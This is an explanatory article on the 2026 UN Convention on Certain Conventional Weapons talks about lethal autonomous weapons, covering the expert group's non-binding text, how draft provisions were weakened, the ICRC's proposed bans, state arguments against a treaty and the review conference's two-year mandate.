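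The government and Anthropic both have reasonable arguments about who should set such limits. The government can argue that elected officials should decide which lawful weapons the country uses, and that a commander cannot plan around a supplier's possible objections. Anthropic can argue that a manufacturer knows its product's faults and need not sell it for a job it cannot yet do safely. The disagreement mattered because "all lawful uses" excludes very little here. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, and the 2023 directive allows them.

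### What the expert group agreed

The UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could change what counts as lawful. The CCW is a treaty with 128 member states, which add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. The expert group adopted its text in the early hours of 5 September 2026, but the official date is 4 September because its chair had proposed stopping the clock the evening before.

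The text is not binding. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, it says states should operate autonomous weapons under responsible human command and control and suitably limit the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area. States should also be able to stop or disable the weapon as far as feasible.

Much of this was already in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, but states changed or removed several parts.

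| Subject | December 2025 draft | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Switching off | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself | Stopping or disabling the weapon, as far as feasible |
| Kinds of target | Military objects only | Restriction removed by July |
| Making and transferring weapons | States to refrain where a weapon cannot comply with IHL | Paragraph removed on 3 September |
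| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Design and development | Rules apply to design, development and use | References removed |

The new wording on the human role could let a government argue that software may exercise the control. Shortly before the group adopted the text, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but in the final wording it modifies only "judgment".

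The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the chair's reasons for dropping the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. The chair left the matter for future negotiations.

The final text also leaves out predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December draft did not mention them, but by July 2026 the draft required all four. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in IHL, and on 3 September the chair tried to keep them by adding explanations. Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and some other governments for diluting provisions that most of the group had supported.

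The remaining requirement is that people can understand the weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. This is less demanding, since an owner may understand that a detector gets one vehicle in ten wrong. Testers still have no international standard to follow.

Human Rights Watch also says that the final text refers only to international humanitarian law, while earlier versions referred to international law in general. The chair later described the text as covering "international law applicable in armed conflict" (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), which could include some human rights law. Either way, it offers little protection to people living under drone patrols before a war starts.

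The draft also stated that only a human may change the weapon's targets or mission parameters. Turkey told the group that it reads this as still allowing a drone to act by itself within parameters that a person has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation" (United Nations). That would sensibly let the patrol drone widen its border buffer without human approval, but not add supply trucks to a target list of tanks. Self-protection is more worrying, because a drone authorised to defend itself might mistake a fighter's warning shots for an attack and fire back, and on Turkey's reading the text would not prohibit this.

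### The bans the ICRC wants

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. One ban would cover weapons whose behaviour nobody can adequately predict. The December draft prohibited using a weapon when its effects could not be anticipated and limited as IHL requires, which mostly restates existing law. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC regards the wider ban as an unresolved issue that had broad support but was left out of the final text.

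The other ban would cover weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting any autonomous weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents a person. Under this ban, the patrol drone could not carry a target profile for "armed man". It could still attack a tank with a crew inside, because the target profile would represent the tank.

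Besides the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers, the ICRC warns that police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. It also warns that armed groups and criminals might get hold of the weapons.

For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to restore the requirement that targets be objects that are military by nature. It also wants the limits described earlier on area, duration, number of strikes and presence of civilians, with a person able to supervise and intervene.

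Bans on particular target profiles have a practical advantage over general rules because investigators can sometimes check compliance. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators recovered code listing the kinds of object the software was trained to attack. If a treaty banned profiles of people, such a list could itself be evidence of a breach, without proof of whom the operators intended to attack. An owner could encrypt or erase the list, so this would work best against careless violators.

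Infantry do much of the fighting in Ukraine, so an army that gave up autonomous weapons against them would lose considerable military capability. It would also be relying on its enemy to do the same.

### The case against a binding treaty

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It sees no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions and expects the weapons to do better under IHL. It accepts that humans must control them but says each state should decide how (United Nations).

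The United States gave more detailed reasons in a paper of 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarises. It argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown that new legal limits are needed. Washington's position has been fairly steady, as the State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a binding instrument.

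Turkey objects to any step towards a binding instrument and wants states to keep working by consensus. It also says the text should not oblige any country to share source code or training data.

Deptula also argues that countries that respect a treaty would give up useful weapons while Russia and China built them anyway, and that a strong deterrent would do more to prevent atrocities than a treaty would. He thinks software, unlike a tired or frightened soldier, could apply the rules consistently.

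Deptula says that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate because, by definition, they select their targets. This argument fails because a weapon can select targets without selecting lawful ones. A landmine, for example, also selects its victim by the ICRC's definition.

The argument that existing law is enough is stronger than its critics often admit. Using explosive drones to look for propane tanks in a city was already unlawful unless the tanks served a military purpose, and Russia launched the drones anyway. A government that ignores the rule of distinction seems unlikely to obey a new protocol, which would in any case bind only the states that join it.

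But existing law leaves many questions open, even for governments that want to comply. They disagree about when an attack begins, how much a commander must foresee and whether a person has to be able to intervene. Austria warned the September meeting against a "myriad of national approaches". One careful state could let the patrol drone fire at trucks near a market while another kept it on the ground, each following the law as it understands it. A treaty could settle some of these disagreements. The non-binding document that Washington prefers could help too, though a state under pressure could abandon it more easily.

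States have banned a weapon before its first use in war. In 1995 CCW members prohibited blinding laser weapons, and 111 states had joined that protocol by May 2026. But armies lost little by giving up these lasers, whereas drones are now central to the war in Ukraine.

### Two more years

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the expert group's text. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. The United States proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version of a non-binding document due by the end of 2029.

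Most governments were closer to the first group. On 29 October, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee to call for negotiations. Five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus), and nine abstained, including China. But as Brazil's ambassador put it, "some countries have the power, some countries have the majority" (Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*). The CCW decides by consensus, so one objection can stop a decision.

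The conference ran until nearly five in the morning on 21 November and could not adopt its agenda. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The expert group has two years to write an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Its previous mandate was only to draft elements of one. The group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, when it will recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was "still open" (A News), while the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

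The group's next session begins on 1 March 2027. It must again work by consensus, so any state that opposed a treaty in November can block a recommendation for one in 2028.
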